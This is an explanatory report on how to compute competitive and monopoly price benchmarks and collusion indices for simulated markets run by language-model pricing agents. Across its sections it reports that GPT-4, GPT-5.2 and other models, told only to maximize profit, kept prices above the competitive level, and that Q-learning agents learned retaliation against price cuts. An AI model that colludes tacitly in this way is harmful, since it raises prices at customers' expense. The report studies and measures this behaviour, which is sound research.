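# Competitive and monopoly price benchmarks for judging collusion by language-model pricing agents

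## Simulated markets, pricing agents and the two reference prices

An LLM pricing agent is a large language model that sets one firm's price each period. Economists and computer scientists run simulated markets in which two or more of these agents set prices for competing firms, and observe the resulting prices over a few hundred periods. They are concerned that the agents may collude, keeping prices high together at their customers' expense. To judge whether prices look collusive, researchers compare them with two benchmarks computed from the market's rules. The competitive price is where the firms would settle if each looked only at the current period, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would choose.

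### One period of the market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, print the full prompt that one of their agents received at the start of period 10. It contains the cost of making a unit ($1), a ceiling on what any customer would pay ($4.51), two short files of notes and the price history. The same model wrote the notes one period earlier, and the plan in them is to stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor. The history shows that in period 9 both firms charged $1.80, and the agent's firm sold 40.83 units for a profit of $32.66. In period 4, it charged $1.75 against the competitor's $2.50, sold 70.54 units and made $52.90. In period 6, it charged $2.15 against the competitor's $2.00 and made only $24.76.

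The agent must write down its observations, rewrite both files of notes, and finish with a single number, which becomes its firm's price for period 10. The competitor's agent does the same in a separate call to the model, with its own notes, and neither sees the other's new price before choosing. A formula then calculates sales and profits from the two prices, each agent's history grows by one entry, and period 11 begins.

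A run is one complete simulated market, from first period to last. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, it lasts 300 periods. The history covers the latest 100 periods, and because the model has no memory between calls, older information is available only if the agent copies it into its notes. Both agents see all posted prices, but each sees only its own sales and profit. Neither gets the demand formula. They are not told that their competitor is a computer or that it uses the same model, and they can communicate only through their prices. They are instructed to maximize long-run profit, and the instructions do not mention cooperation.

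Language models' outputs are partly random, so two runs with identical instructions can produce different results. Fish and colleagues therefore ran their main two-firm market 21 times for each version of the instructions and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods of each run. The unit of observation is the run rather than the period because periods within a run depend heavily on one another.

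### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The firms are in Bertrand competition, which means they set their prices simultaneously and buyers then decide what to buy and from whom. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The Bertrand–Nash price, written p^N, is therefore the price at which no firm could earn more in the current period by changing only its own price.

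That price depends on how similar the products are. If they are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. A firm can take the whole market by undercutting its competitor by a cent, so the firms keep undercutting each other until price falls to the cost of making one more unit. If the products differ, some customers stay with the more expensive seller because they prefer its product. A price cut then wins fewer new buyers while reducing the margin on all the existing ones, so undercutting stops being profitable while price is still above cost. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, follow the usual convention of calling the one-period Nash outcome "competitive" in both cases. But in the market that Fish and colleagues use, where the products differ, p^N is about $1.47 on a unit cost of $1, so even the "competitive" firms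 earn a comfortable margin.

The joint-monopoly price, p^M, maximizes the firms' combined profit. When one of two rivals raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other. An owner of both firms would still earn money from those customers, so it would have less reason to hold prices down than a competing firm does. In the same market, p^M is about $1.92.

These two benchmarks help interpret round 9 of the example. At $1.80 each, the firms were charging well over the competitive price. Each earned a profit of $32.66, close to the $33.75 it would earn under joint monopoly and far above the $22.29 of the Bertrand–Nash outcome. It would be rash to conclude much from this, because prices had been falling for several rounds, from above $2, and nothing in the first nine rounds shows where they would stop falling. This is a good reason to measure at the end of a run.

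Any price above p^N is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Two agents may keep prices above p^N because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut, or because they have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable.

### Why high prices can last

Suppose both firms charge the joint-monopoly price and earn about $34 each. Under that market's demand formula, a firm that cuts its price to about $1.66 makes roughly $41 in that period, while the other falls to about $20. If the firms competed only once, each would have reason to cut its price. But they compete repeatedly, so the other firm can respond with its own cut. If both then drop to the Bertrand–Nash price, the firm that cut first gains $7 once and loses more than $11 in every later period. A firm that cares enough about later profits will therefore keep the high price. How much it must care depends on the punishment. In the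 simplest textbook version, called grim trigger, a single cut ends cooperation for good. For this case, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put the market's threshold at a discount factor of about 0.4, meaning that cooperation at the monopoly price can hold as long as a dollar of profit next period is worth at least 40 cents to the firm today.

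This argument does not require the firms to communicate. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls collusion explicit when an agreement maintains it, and tacit when competitors coordinate without communicating because they recognise that their profits depend on each other's actions. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, similarly define tacit collusion as the ability to coordinate on higher prices or profits even without explicit agreement. Sales managers who meet to fix a price list are colluding explicitly, while two petrol stations may be colluding tacitly if each has learned that the other will match a price cut within hours. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, which is why competition authorities worry about the prospect of software that colludes without one. The agents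 in the simulations have no channel for making an agreement, so they could only collude tacitly.

### Why researchers simulate

Repeated-game theory shows which prices a pair of agents can sustain, but, as Bichler and colleagues note, it does not predict which price a particular adaptive process will reach. When firms are patient, the threat of retaliation can support the monopoly price and many lower prices, and the Bertrand–Nash price also remains an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues judged the joint behaviour of several learning algorithms too complex for analytical results with present tools.

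Field data are no easy substitute for simulated markets. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently to have generated public data at scale. Even with plenty of data, collusion would be hard to see in prices. If the unit cost were about $1.38 instead of $1, with everything else in the formula unchanged, the $1.80 from round 9 would be the Bertrand–Nash price, and two firms charging it would be competing as hard as the one-period theory predicts. An observer who sees the prices but not the costs cannot tell the two cases apart. An investigator of a real market has to estimate costs and how buyers would respond to prices that nobody has charged, and any error in these estimates moves both reference prices.

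In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the demand formula and the costs, and can therefore calculate the competitive and monopoly prices and the profits at each. This is the method's main attraction. Researchers can report that prices ended halfway between the two benchmarks, whereas in a field study they might only be able to say that prices were high.

The experimenter can also intervene. Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a different sentence, and compared the price it then set with its original price. A court cannot run this test on a human sales manager. But the control makes the market less realistic, with only a handful of sellers, one product each, and buyers who follow a formula.

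### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and colleagues built the test market for an older kind of pricing software, agents that used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation and corrects one entry after each period. It usually picks the price with the highest estimated value but sometimes tries one at random. In the baseline, two firms chose from 15 prices and each agent remembered only the previous period's pair of prices, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 situations.

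The agents had no instruction to collude and no prior knowledge of the market. Depending on how the experimenters tuned learning and experimentation, average profits ended 70 to 90 percent of the way from the Bertrand–Nash level to the monopoly level. Earlier simulations had also found high prices, but Calvano and colleagues went on to test why prices stayed high. They took pairs of agents whose behaviour had settled and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other agent then cut its own price by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit, which gives slightly less weight to later profits, by 3 to 4 percent on average. Something like retaliation, which no one had programmed, therefore kept prices high.

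The agents learned so slowly that a sceptic in 2020 could reasonably doubt that any firm would tolerate such a program. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as finished once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row, and in the middle of their range of settings this took 850,000 periods on average. At five minutes a period, that is about eight years of trading, much of it at prices picked partly at random, though profits began to rise well before the end. A firm could train its program in advance on a simulated market, but what the agents learned was largely specific to their partner. When the researchers matched trained agents with new opponents, the average gain over competitive profit dropped from 85 percent of the possible maximum to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

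Language models weaken that objection because they are already trained on a vast amount of general text and don't need long training in the particular market. Fish and colleagues used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, but replaced the Q-learning programs with language models and let them set any price instead of choosing from a fixed menu. The first version of their paper, from January 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4; the latest, from August 2026, adds runs with the much newer GPT-5.2. Both models reached supracompetitive prices within 300 periods, though how high GPT-4's prices were depended on the wording of its instructions.

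Speed also gives sellers a reason to switch to language models. Bichler and colleagues set language models against standard learning programs in a market with identical goods. Standard programs that learned only from their own profits and played one another needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. A language model could exploit this slow learning and earn more than its opponent, though the advantage largely disappeared against programs that also used the competitor's observed price. If such results carry over to real shops, sellers may adopt language models for ordinary commercial reasons and end up competing with others who have done the same.

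Some firms have begun using AI to set prices, although not all of these systems are language models. The Business Times' *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers* reports that airlines including Delta Air Lines and Virgin Atlantic are increasingly adopting AI pricing, and that nearly a dozen use a platform from the Israeli startup Fetcherr. Keppo and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop.

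The simulated market has changed little between studies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies sellers using models from four different companies, takes its demand formula from Calvano and colleagues and its prompt and memory structure from Fish and colleagues. Sharing a market makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence on language models and collusion depends on one demand formula and the two reference prices that follow from it.

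## Computing the competitive and monopoly prices

Economists call that formula logit demand. When n firms charge prices p_1 to p_n, the share of potential customers who buy from firm i is

s_i = exp((a_i − p_i)/μ) / [exp(a_0/μ) + exp((a_1 − p_1)/μ) + … + exp((a_n − p_n)/μ)]

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Every product has a weight, which rises with its quality a_i and falls with its price. Buying nothing has a weight too, exp(a_0/μ). A product's share is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

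The formula follows from a simple model of how customers choose. Each customer values product i at a_i − p_i plus a random amount for personal taste, values buying nothing at a_0 plus another random amount, and takes the best option. Quality is therefore measured in money, so a product keeps the same share if its quality and price both rise by 10 cents. The parameter μ controls how much tastes vary. As μ approaches zero, the products become interchangeable, and a one-cent price difference sends nearly every customer to the lower-priced product.

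Most studies of LLM pricing agents use the values of the earlier Q-learning market: a = 2 for every product, a_0 = 0, μ = 0.25 and a unit cost c of 1. If the unit is a dollar, each random taste amount has a standard deviation of about 32 cents. A product priced at p has a weight of exp(8 − 4p), and buying nothing has a weight of 1. In period 9 of the run described earlier, both firms charged $1.80, so each had a weight of exp(0.8), or 2.2255. Each firm's share was therefore 2.2255/5.4511, or 40.83 percent. With 100 potential customers, that is the 40.83 units in the agent's price history. The remaining 18 percent or so of customers bought nothing.

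### Deriving the two prices

A firm's profit per potential customer is (p − c)s. Suppose it raises its price slightly while its rivals hold theirs. It earns the increase on every customer it keeps, a gain of s per dollar of increase, and loses the margin p − c on every customer who leaves. Under logit demand, customers leave at the rate s(1 − s)/μ. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so s = (p − c)s(1 − s)/μ, or

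p − c = μ/(1 − s).

A tiny firm should therefore add only μ, or 25 cents, to its cost. A firm with half the market should add 50 cents, because a price increase applies to many existing customers and there are fewer left to win over. When n identical firms all follow the rule at the same price, that price is p^N. Only one price satisfies this condition, because as p rises, the left side of the rule rises, while the shares fall and the right side falls with them.

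The joint monopolist raises all the prices together. Customers who might have switched between its products no longer matter, and it loses only those who stop buying. If s_0 is the share who buy nothing, the combined share 1 − s_0 falls at the rate s_0(1 − s_0)/μ, and the same reasoning gives

p − c = μ/s_0.

In both equations, the markup is μ divided by the share of customers who don't buy from the price-setter. For a single firm, that share includes its rivals' customers as well as people who buy nothing, while for the joint monopolist it includes only people who buy nothing.

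The demand formula has to include the option of buying nothing. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the monopoly price has a unique, finite value because of this outside option. Without it, two identical firms would split the market in half at any common price. The Nash price would still exist, at $1.50, but a monopolist could raise both prices without limit and lose no sales.

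### The duopoly by hand

Neither equation gives the price directly, because the share on the right depends on the price on the left. One solution is to guess a price, compute the share, put it into the equation to get a new price, and repeat. Starting from cost, the Nash price takes four rounds:

| Price tried | Weight, exp(8 − 4p) | Each firm's share | Next price, 1 + 0.25/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
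| 1.0000 | 54.60 | 0.4955 | 1.4955 |
| 1.4955 | 7.523 | 0.4688 | 1.4707 |
| 1.4707 | 8.309 | 0.4716 | 1.4731 |
| 1.4731 | 8.227 | 0.4714 | 1.4729 |

The error changes sign each time and shrinks about tenfold, so p^N is 1.473 to three decimals.

The same method fails for the monopoly price. Starting from 1.90, which is already close, the equation p = 1 + 0.25/s_0 gives 2.00, then 1.76, then 2.57. Near the solution, every error comes back about 2.7 times as large with the opposite sign. This is a known hazard. Morrow and Skerlos (2010), in *Fixed-Point Approaches to Computing Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Mixed Logit Demand*, warn that repeating the standard markup equation need not converge, even from a starting point near the answer. They recommend a rearranged version, which in this market becomes

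p = c + μ + (joint profit per potential customer at p).

This equation has the same solution, but profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so an error in the guess hardly affects the next price. With a first guess of p = 2, every weight equals 1, so each firm has a third of the customers and joint profit is 2/3. The next price is 1 + 0.25 + 0.6667 = 1.9167. The following rounds give 1.9249 and 1.9250, so p^M is 1.925.

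| | Bertrand–Nash | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Each firm's share | 47.1% | 36.5% |
| Share buying nothing | 5.7% | 27.0% |
| Profit per firm, per potential customer | 0.2229 | 0.3375 |
| Profit per firm, 100 potential customers | 22.29 | 33.75 |
| Profit of both firms, 100 potential customers | 44.59 | 67.50 |

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, uses the same competitive price of 1.473 and monopoly price of 1.925. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives more digits, which are useful for testing code. Its competitive price is 1.472927, with a profit per firm of 0.222927, and its monopoly price is 1.924981, with a profit per firm of 0.337490.

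### Why published figures differ

The last three rows of the table describe the same market, but different papers report different rows. Fish and colleagues multiply every share by β = 100 because they think "80.4 units sold" looks more natural to a language model than "0.804 units sold". Their competitive and monopoly profit benchmarks are therefore 22.29 and 33.75 per firm. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same demand and the same β, but reports the benchmarks as totals for the two firms, 44.6 and 67.5.

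The difference is easy to miss because the caption of Lu and colleagues' results chart calls the same two numbers per-agent profits. Taking the caption literally would reverse the verdict. Two agents in perfect collusion earn 33.75 each, which is less than the supposed competitive level of 44.6 each, so they would seem to be in a price war. Lu and colleagues also give the monopoly price as 1.93, where Fish and colleagues have 1.92. This harmless discrepancy probably comes from rounding the unrounded value, 1.92498, first to 1.925 and then to 1.93.

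The benchmark prices also depend on the currency unit. Fish and colleagues divide prices by a constant α inside the demand formula and multiply costs by it, which amounts to quoting the same market in another currency. They use α = 1, 3.2 and 10 equally often. At α = 10, the unit cost is 10, p^N is 14.73, p^M is 19.25, and profits are ten times as large as at α = 1. They vary α because a language model might respond differently to a price of 1.47 than to one of 14.73, although a rational firm would behave identically in all three versions. Dividing the results by α puts all the runs on one scale.

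### Choices that move a benchmark

"Monopoly price" can refer to two different prices in these experiments. Researchers often test a model by letting it price one product with no competitor, where the markup rule gives a best price of about 1.80. A joint monopolist charges more, 1.925, because it keeps the customers who switch between its two products. Using 1.80 as the monopoly benchmark in the two-firm market would suggest that the agents in period 9 had reached full monopoly pricing, when they had covered a little under three quarters of the distance from p^N to p^M.

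Adding firms lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. For four firms, *Who Leads and Who Collects* computes a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. When Garra added a seller to a two-firm market as a possible remedy for high prices, the results needed a new Nash benchmark, because prices would have fallen somewhat even between perfectly competitive firms.

If firms differ in quality or cost, each has its own Nash price, and the markup equations must be solved together. Fish and colleagues ran one version in which the second firm's quality was 2.75 instead of 2. Solving the equations for that market gives Nash prices of about 1.34 for the weaker firm and 1.86 for the stronger. The simple method from the table above fails here because the stronger firm's price overshoots by more each round. A solver instead has to find each firm's full best response in turn.

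The joint monopolist, by contrast, would charge about 2.38 for both products. Under logit demand with a common μ, it adds the same markup to every product, so its prices differ only where costs do. At those prices, nearly everyone who buys chooses the better product. Per 100 potential customers, the stronger firm's profit rises from about 60.5 to 108, while the weaker firm's falls from 9.4 to 5.4, so the weaker firm would be better off competing. Two self-interested firms would not sustain joint monopoly unless the stronger one could compensate the weaker, which agents that only post prices cannot do. Joint monopoly remains a valid upper limit on the firms' combined profit, but it makes little sense as a target for each firm separately. Fish and colleagues give the monopoly profit for this market only as a total.

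Differences in cost work in a similar way, because shares and markups depend on quality minus cost. If every firm's quality and cost both rise by 20 cents, all the benchmark prices rise by 20 cents and profits stay the same.

More elaborate demand formulas usually require a numerical optimizer. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) uses nested logit, which sorts products into groups and lets customers switch more readily within a group than between groups. Its monopoly benchmark is the list of prices that maximizes total profit. The program searches for these prices starting with every price at cost, to a tolerance of one part in 100 million. Not every formula is guaranteed to have a solution. *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) discusses a model in which customers respond to the logarithm of price. If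 they respond weakly enough, no finite price maximizes profit, and an optimizer would return whatever upper limit its author had set.

**Random demand.** In another version, Fish and colleagues drew a_0 each period from −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the same prices sold different amounts in different periods. Firms then have to maximize profit averaged over the three cases. The shocks were so small that the benchmark prices moved by less than 0.1 percent and the profits by less than 0.2 percent. Larger shocks could matter, so it is safer to average the profits and solve again, because profit at average demand is not the same as average profit.

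A price ceiling above p^M does not change either benchmark. The $4.51 limit in the prompt described earlier is about 2.34 times p^M, and fewer than one customer in 10,000 would buy if both firms charged it. A ceiling between p^N and p^M is the highest price the firms can charge, so it should replace p^M as the monopoly benchmark. If the ceiling is below p^N, both benchmarks equal the ceiling, and the experiment can no longer distinguish competition from collusion.

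Limiting agents to a fixed menu of prices can also distort comparisons with the benchmarks. The 15 prices available to the Q-learning programs did not include p^N. If two firms both chose the nearest price above it, about 1.505, they would earn about 12 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion, only because the menu left out p^N.

### Benchmarks in other markets

When the products are identical and the cheapest seller serves everyone, the logit equations do not apply. The Nash price is marginal cost, and the monopoly price is the most that customers will pay. In Bichler and colleagues' version, each unit costs the seller 0.10, and 1,000 customers each buy one unit at any price up to 0.36, so the Nash price is 0.10 and the monopoly price is 0.36.

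That holds exactly only if firms can undercut by arbitrarily small amounts. Many of the sellers in these experiments choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, 0.013 apart. Suppose two of them charge 0.126, two steps above cost. They split the customers and earn 500 × 0.026 = 13 each. A firm that drops one step sells to all 1,000 customers at a margin of 0.013, and again earns 13. It gains nothing, so 0.126 is an equilibrium as well. At three steps above cost each earns 19.5 and an undercutter would earn 26, so that price cannot last. Bichler and colleagues show that with n firms a common price k steps above cost is an equilibrium only if k is at most n/(n − 1). Two firms thus have three competitive prices, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, and larger markets have only the first two. Two sellers who settle at 0.126 have covered a tenth of the distance to the monopoly price without any collusion, so it is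 sensible to treat the competitive benchmark here as a range. (Experiments with both identical goods and quantity competition appear later, with the effects of market design.)

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. The benchmarks are therefore quantities, and collusion shows up as low output. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studies two firms that can each make two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' total output of it. In one version, each firm has a specialty, which it makes for 40 a unit, and it makes the other product for 50.

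For a given product, the low-cost firm maximizes its profit when q_1 + q_2/2 = 60, and the high-cost firm when q_2 + q_1/2 = 50. Solving these equations gives outputs of 46.7 and 26.7, for a total of 73.3 units at a price of 63.33. A joint owner would have each product made only by the firm with the lower cost, and would sell 60 units of each at a price of 70. Under full collusion, each firm therefore stops making one of the products, which an average price would not show. Lin and colleagues compute the competitive outcome numerically, letting each firm in turn choose its best quantities until neither changes them by more than a hundred-millionth of a unit.

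Fish and colleagues also ran a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The agents are buyers here, so collusion means bidding too little. Both bidders value the item at the same known amount, v. If the top bid is below v, the other bidder can bid slightly more and still profit, so in equilibrium both bid v and earn nothing. With full collusion, both bid next to nothing and a random draw decides who gets the item, so each earns about v/2 on average.

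Rounding matters here as it did with the price grid. Fish and colleagues note that when bids are in whole cents, there are additional equilibria with bids one cent below v. Two bids of v − 2¢ are also just stable, because each bidder expects to earn one cent and would earn exactly one cent for certain by bidding a cent more. With v between 1 and 10, these gaps are too small to be mistaken for collusion.

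### Checking the numbers

An error in a benchmark distorts every result measured against it and can't be detected from the agents' behavior. Profits provide a quick check. In the standard logit market, each firm's profit per potential customer at p^N should equal its markup minus μ, or 0.4729 − 0.25 = 0.2229. At p^M, the two firms' *joint* profit should equal the markup minus μ, or 0.9250 − 0.25 = 0.6750, which is 0.3375 per firm. This check catches a total profit mislabeled as a per-firm figure. Running both prices through the simulator's own demand function will also expose a forgotten α or β.

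The monopoly price needs a little more care because joint profit is nearly flat around its peak. Two firms charging 1.90 instead of 1.925 lose only 0.13 percent of their combined profit. A search over a coarse list of prices can therefore miss the right price by a cent or two with almost no effect on profit. *Market Signal Injection* warns that its stored monopoly benchmark may be slightly off for this reason. Substituting the price into p − c = μ/s_0 is a stricter test, since at 1.90 the left side is 0.90 and the right side is about 1.00.

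Best-response iteration is the standard check on the Nash price. The analyst fixes one firm's price, finds the other firm's most profitable reply, then finds the first firm's best reply to that, and continues until the prices stop changing. In the standard duopoly, if one firm starts at 1.00, the successive replies are 1.319, 1.412, 1.448 and 1.462. If it starts at 3.00, they are 1.799, 1.613, 1.533 and 1.499. Both sequences reach 1.473 within about ten rounds.

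Starting from several prices matters because some markets have more than one equilibrium, and a single starting price would lead to only one of them. With identical goods and the 21-price grid, a sequence that starts high stops at 0.126 or 0.113, depending on how the program breaks ties, while one that starts at 0.100 can stay there.

The last test applies the definition of p^N directly by holding one firm's price at 1.473 and recording the other firm's profit at every price it could charge. With 100 potential customers, the second firm earns 22.29 at 1.473, 22.24 at 1.45, 22.23 at 1.50, and about 21.77 at either 1.40 or 1.55. The scan should cover the whole range because a price can be more profitable than those near it but less profitable than a distant one. When the scan is repeated with the rival at p^M, it should show that the firm can earn more by cutting its price to about 1.66. If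 it doesn't, the program is probably changing both firms' prices at once.

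## Turning prices and profits into a collusion index

Once the benchmarks are right, a researcher still has to reduce hundreds of periods of prices to a few numbers. Studies of LLM pricing agents mostly use these three:

- profit index: Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)
- price index: Δp = (average price − p^N) / (p^M − p^N)
- price elevation: (average price − p^N) / p^N

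Both indices are 0 at the Bertrand–Nash outcome and 1 at joint monopoly. Calvano and colleagues used the profit index to measure their Q-learning programs, which scored the 70 to 90 percent reported earlier. Keppo and colleagues first report price elevation, the percentage by which prices exceed p^N. Two of their agents, both told to care about future profits, settled at an average price of $1.80, an elevation of 22 percent.

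The symbols are not standardized. Garra uses Δ for what this report calls the price index, and reports a Δ of 0.57 for seven runs with an average price of 1.73. Two firms that steadily charged 1.73 would have a *profit* index of 0.78, so a reader who compared Garra's figure with a profit-based Δ from another paper could badly underestimate how collusive the agents were. Bichler and colleagues use a price index that runs from marginal cost to the price ceiling. That suits their market, where the goods are identical and the competitive price is close to cost. In the logit duopoly, an index running from cost to the monopoly price would give firms charging the competitive price a score of 0.51.

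### What each measure hides

Price elevation doesn't show how far prices could have risen. In the standard duopoly the monopoly price is 31 percent above p^N, so an elevation of 22 percent is most of the way to the monopoly price. With four firms the monopoly price is 54 percent above p^N, and the same elevation is only two fifths of the way. Elevation also depends on the level of costs. Adding a dollar to both quality and cost in the duopoly would leave profits unchanged, but the monopoly price would then be only 18 percent above p^N.

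The elevation also doesn't show whether agents have priced above the monopoly level. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the average price was 2.312, far above the monopoly price of 1.925. Two firms that both charged 2.312 would have a profit index of only 0.14, even though the elevation of 57 percent suggests much stronger collusion than 22 percent does.

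The price index does show an overshoot (it is 1.86 here), but it doesn't account for how much each firm sells. Suppose one firm charges 1.56 and the other 2.02. The average of the two prices is 1.79 and the price index is 0.70, but the cheaper firm makes 86 percent of the sales, so customers pay 1.62 on average.

The profit index accounts for sales, but it doesn't show how profit is split between firms. In the same example, the index is 0.42 for the market, but 1.73 for the cheaper firm alone and −0.88 for the other. The split was also uneven in one run by Bichler and colleagues, where two agents together earned about 90 percent of the monopoly profit and one of them took 96 percent of their combined profit.

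One remedy is to average the scores differently. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) uses a generalized mean with an exponent of 0.5, which averages the square roots of the firms' individual scores and squares the result. Two firms that score 1 and 0 then get 0.25 together instead of 0.5. Negative scores have no real square root, so they must first be set to zero, which discards information about firms doing worse than under competition. Reporting each firm's profit separately is simpler and keeps this information.

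None of the three measures shows how prices move over time. In another run by Bichler and colleagues, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other followed at a lower one, and the market price cycled repeatedly, averaging 0.26. A market that stayed at 0.26 would get the same score.

### Why the indices differ even in a calm market

Suppose two identical firms charge the same price as each other in every period of every run. Their profit index and price index will still differ. These are the values for the standard duopoly, with 100 potential customers:

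| Price both firms charge | Price index | Price elevation | Profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 0% | 22.29 | 0 |
| 1.586 | 0.25 | 8% | 26.74 | 0.39 |
| 1.699 | 0.50 | 15% | 30.39 | 0.71 |
| 1.812 | 0.75 | 23% | 32.86 | 0.92 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 31% | 33.75 | 1 |
| 2.151 | 1.50 | 46% | 30.06 | 0.68 |
| 2.350 | 1.94 | 60% | 22.29 | 0 |

Joint profit is nearly flat around the monopoly price, so most of the gain from collusion comes from the first part of the price increase. Firms that raise prices halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level already earn 71 percent of the extra profit.

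When firms charge a common price, the price index Δp converts roughly to the profit index Δ by Δ ≈ 1 − (1 − Δp)². The formula is exact when demand is linear in the common price, and in this logit market it is off by about 0.05 at most between p^N and p^M. It can be used to check published results. A price index of 0.5 implies a profit index of about 0.75, so if a study reports 0.5 for both, the firms were not simply charging a steady common price.

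Bichler and colleagues note that with identical goods and a fixed number of buyers, their price index equals joint profit on the same scale, because customers keep buying until the price reaches the ceiling. The two are equal only if the index uses the lowest posted price, which is the one customers pay.

### GPT-5.2: high prices, modest profits

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their duopoly experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning effort. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19 per firm. They describe both figures as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, which is true only loosely:

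Δp = (1.79 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.70

Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43

With steady prices, the profit index would be higher than the price index. Two firms that always charged 1.79 would each make 32.49, for a profit index of 0.89. The agents' gain over competitive profits was less than half as large.

The likely explanation is that prices varied around the average. The following patterns all have an average price of 1.79:

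| Pattern | Average profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms always charge 1.79 | 32.49 | 0.89 |
| Both move together, half the time at 1.59 and half at 1.99 | 30.16 | 0.69 |
| One firm stays at 1.59, the other at 1.99 | 28.29 | 0.52 |
| Both move together, half the time at 1.49 and half at 2.09 | 27.38 | 0.44 |
| One firm stays at 1.56, the other at 2.02 | 27.13 | 0.42 |

A 40-cent price gap between firms lowers profit more than a 40-cent swing over time, because the cheaper firm takes customers from the more expensive one and serves them at a lower margin. Differences between runs affect the index in the same way as differences between periods. If both firms charged 1.49 in half of the runs and 2.09 in the other half, the profit index would again be 0.44. So several quite different sets of runs would fit the published averages.

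The median price was 1.72 and the median profit 29.19, which give a price index of 0.55 and a profit index of 0.60. The profit index is therefore higher than the price index, the reverse of the order the means give. The mean price is above its median and the mean profit is below its median, probably because a few runs had very high prices and poor profits, though I would not expect those runs to explain everything.

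Eighteen runs at 1.72 and three at 2.21 would give the right average price but a profit index of 0.72. Prices must also have varied within runs, or differed more between runs than this.

The choice of index can change which agents look more collusive. In the older GPT-4 runs whose instructions mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.62, which give a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. GPT-5.2 charged higher prices than these GPT-4 agents but earned lower profits.

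### Prices above the monopoly level

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls it irrational to price above the monopoly level, since demand falls even without competition. That is correct, but language models sometimes do it anyway, which makes the profit index hard to interpret.

The clearest case comes from *Who Leads and Who Collects*, in a market where all four sellers used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, but the sellers charged 2.62 on average over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. This was more than a cartel would have charged, and so many customers stopped buying that the firms earned less than under competition. As a result, the price index was 1.78 and the profit index was −0.15. Someone looking only at the profit index could mistake this outcome for a mild price war.

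Four firms would get a profit index of −0.15 if they all charged about 1.26, slightly below the competitive price, or if they all charged about 2.80. A negative profit index therefore does not necessarily mean that the firms are competing.

The average of −0.15 also combines very different runs. In 14 of the 20, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The other four ended near the monopoly profit. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last.

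Sellers using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overshot in a different way, all opening at 3.00 and, in some runs, staying there. At that price each firm earns about 42 percent of its Nash profit, and the profit index is −0.40. A firm that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned roughly 16 times as much in that period, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

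The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. It puts four of the 20 Gemini runs at 3.00, but also counts 18 of the 20 as earning substantially more than Nash profit. The averages are more consistent with the second count. With four runs at −0.40, a mean of 0.72 would require all 16 others to score almost exactly 1, but the median was 0.87. Two runs stuck at 3.00 and two at less extreme prices would fit these figures much better.

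### Outcome categories and consumer surplus

*Who Leads and Who Collects* deals with the problem by also sorting every run into one of five categories:

| Category | Rule | Gemini runs | GPT runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-monopoly | Δ of at least 0.6 | 16 | 4 |
| Partial collusion | Δ between 0.15 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-Nash | Δ of at most 0.15, price in the normal range | 0 | 0 |
| Over-priced | average price more than 0.3 above p^M | 4 | 14 |
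| Below cost | average price below 0.95 | 0 | 2 |

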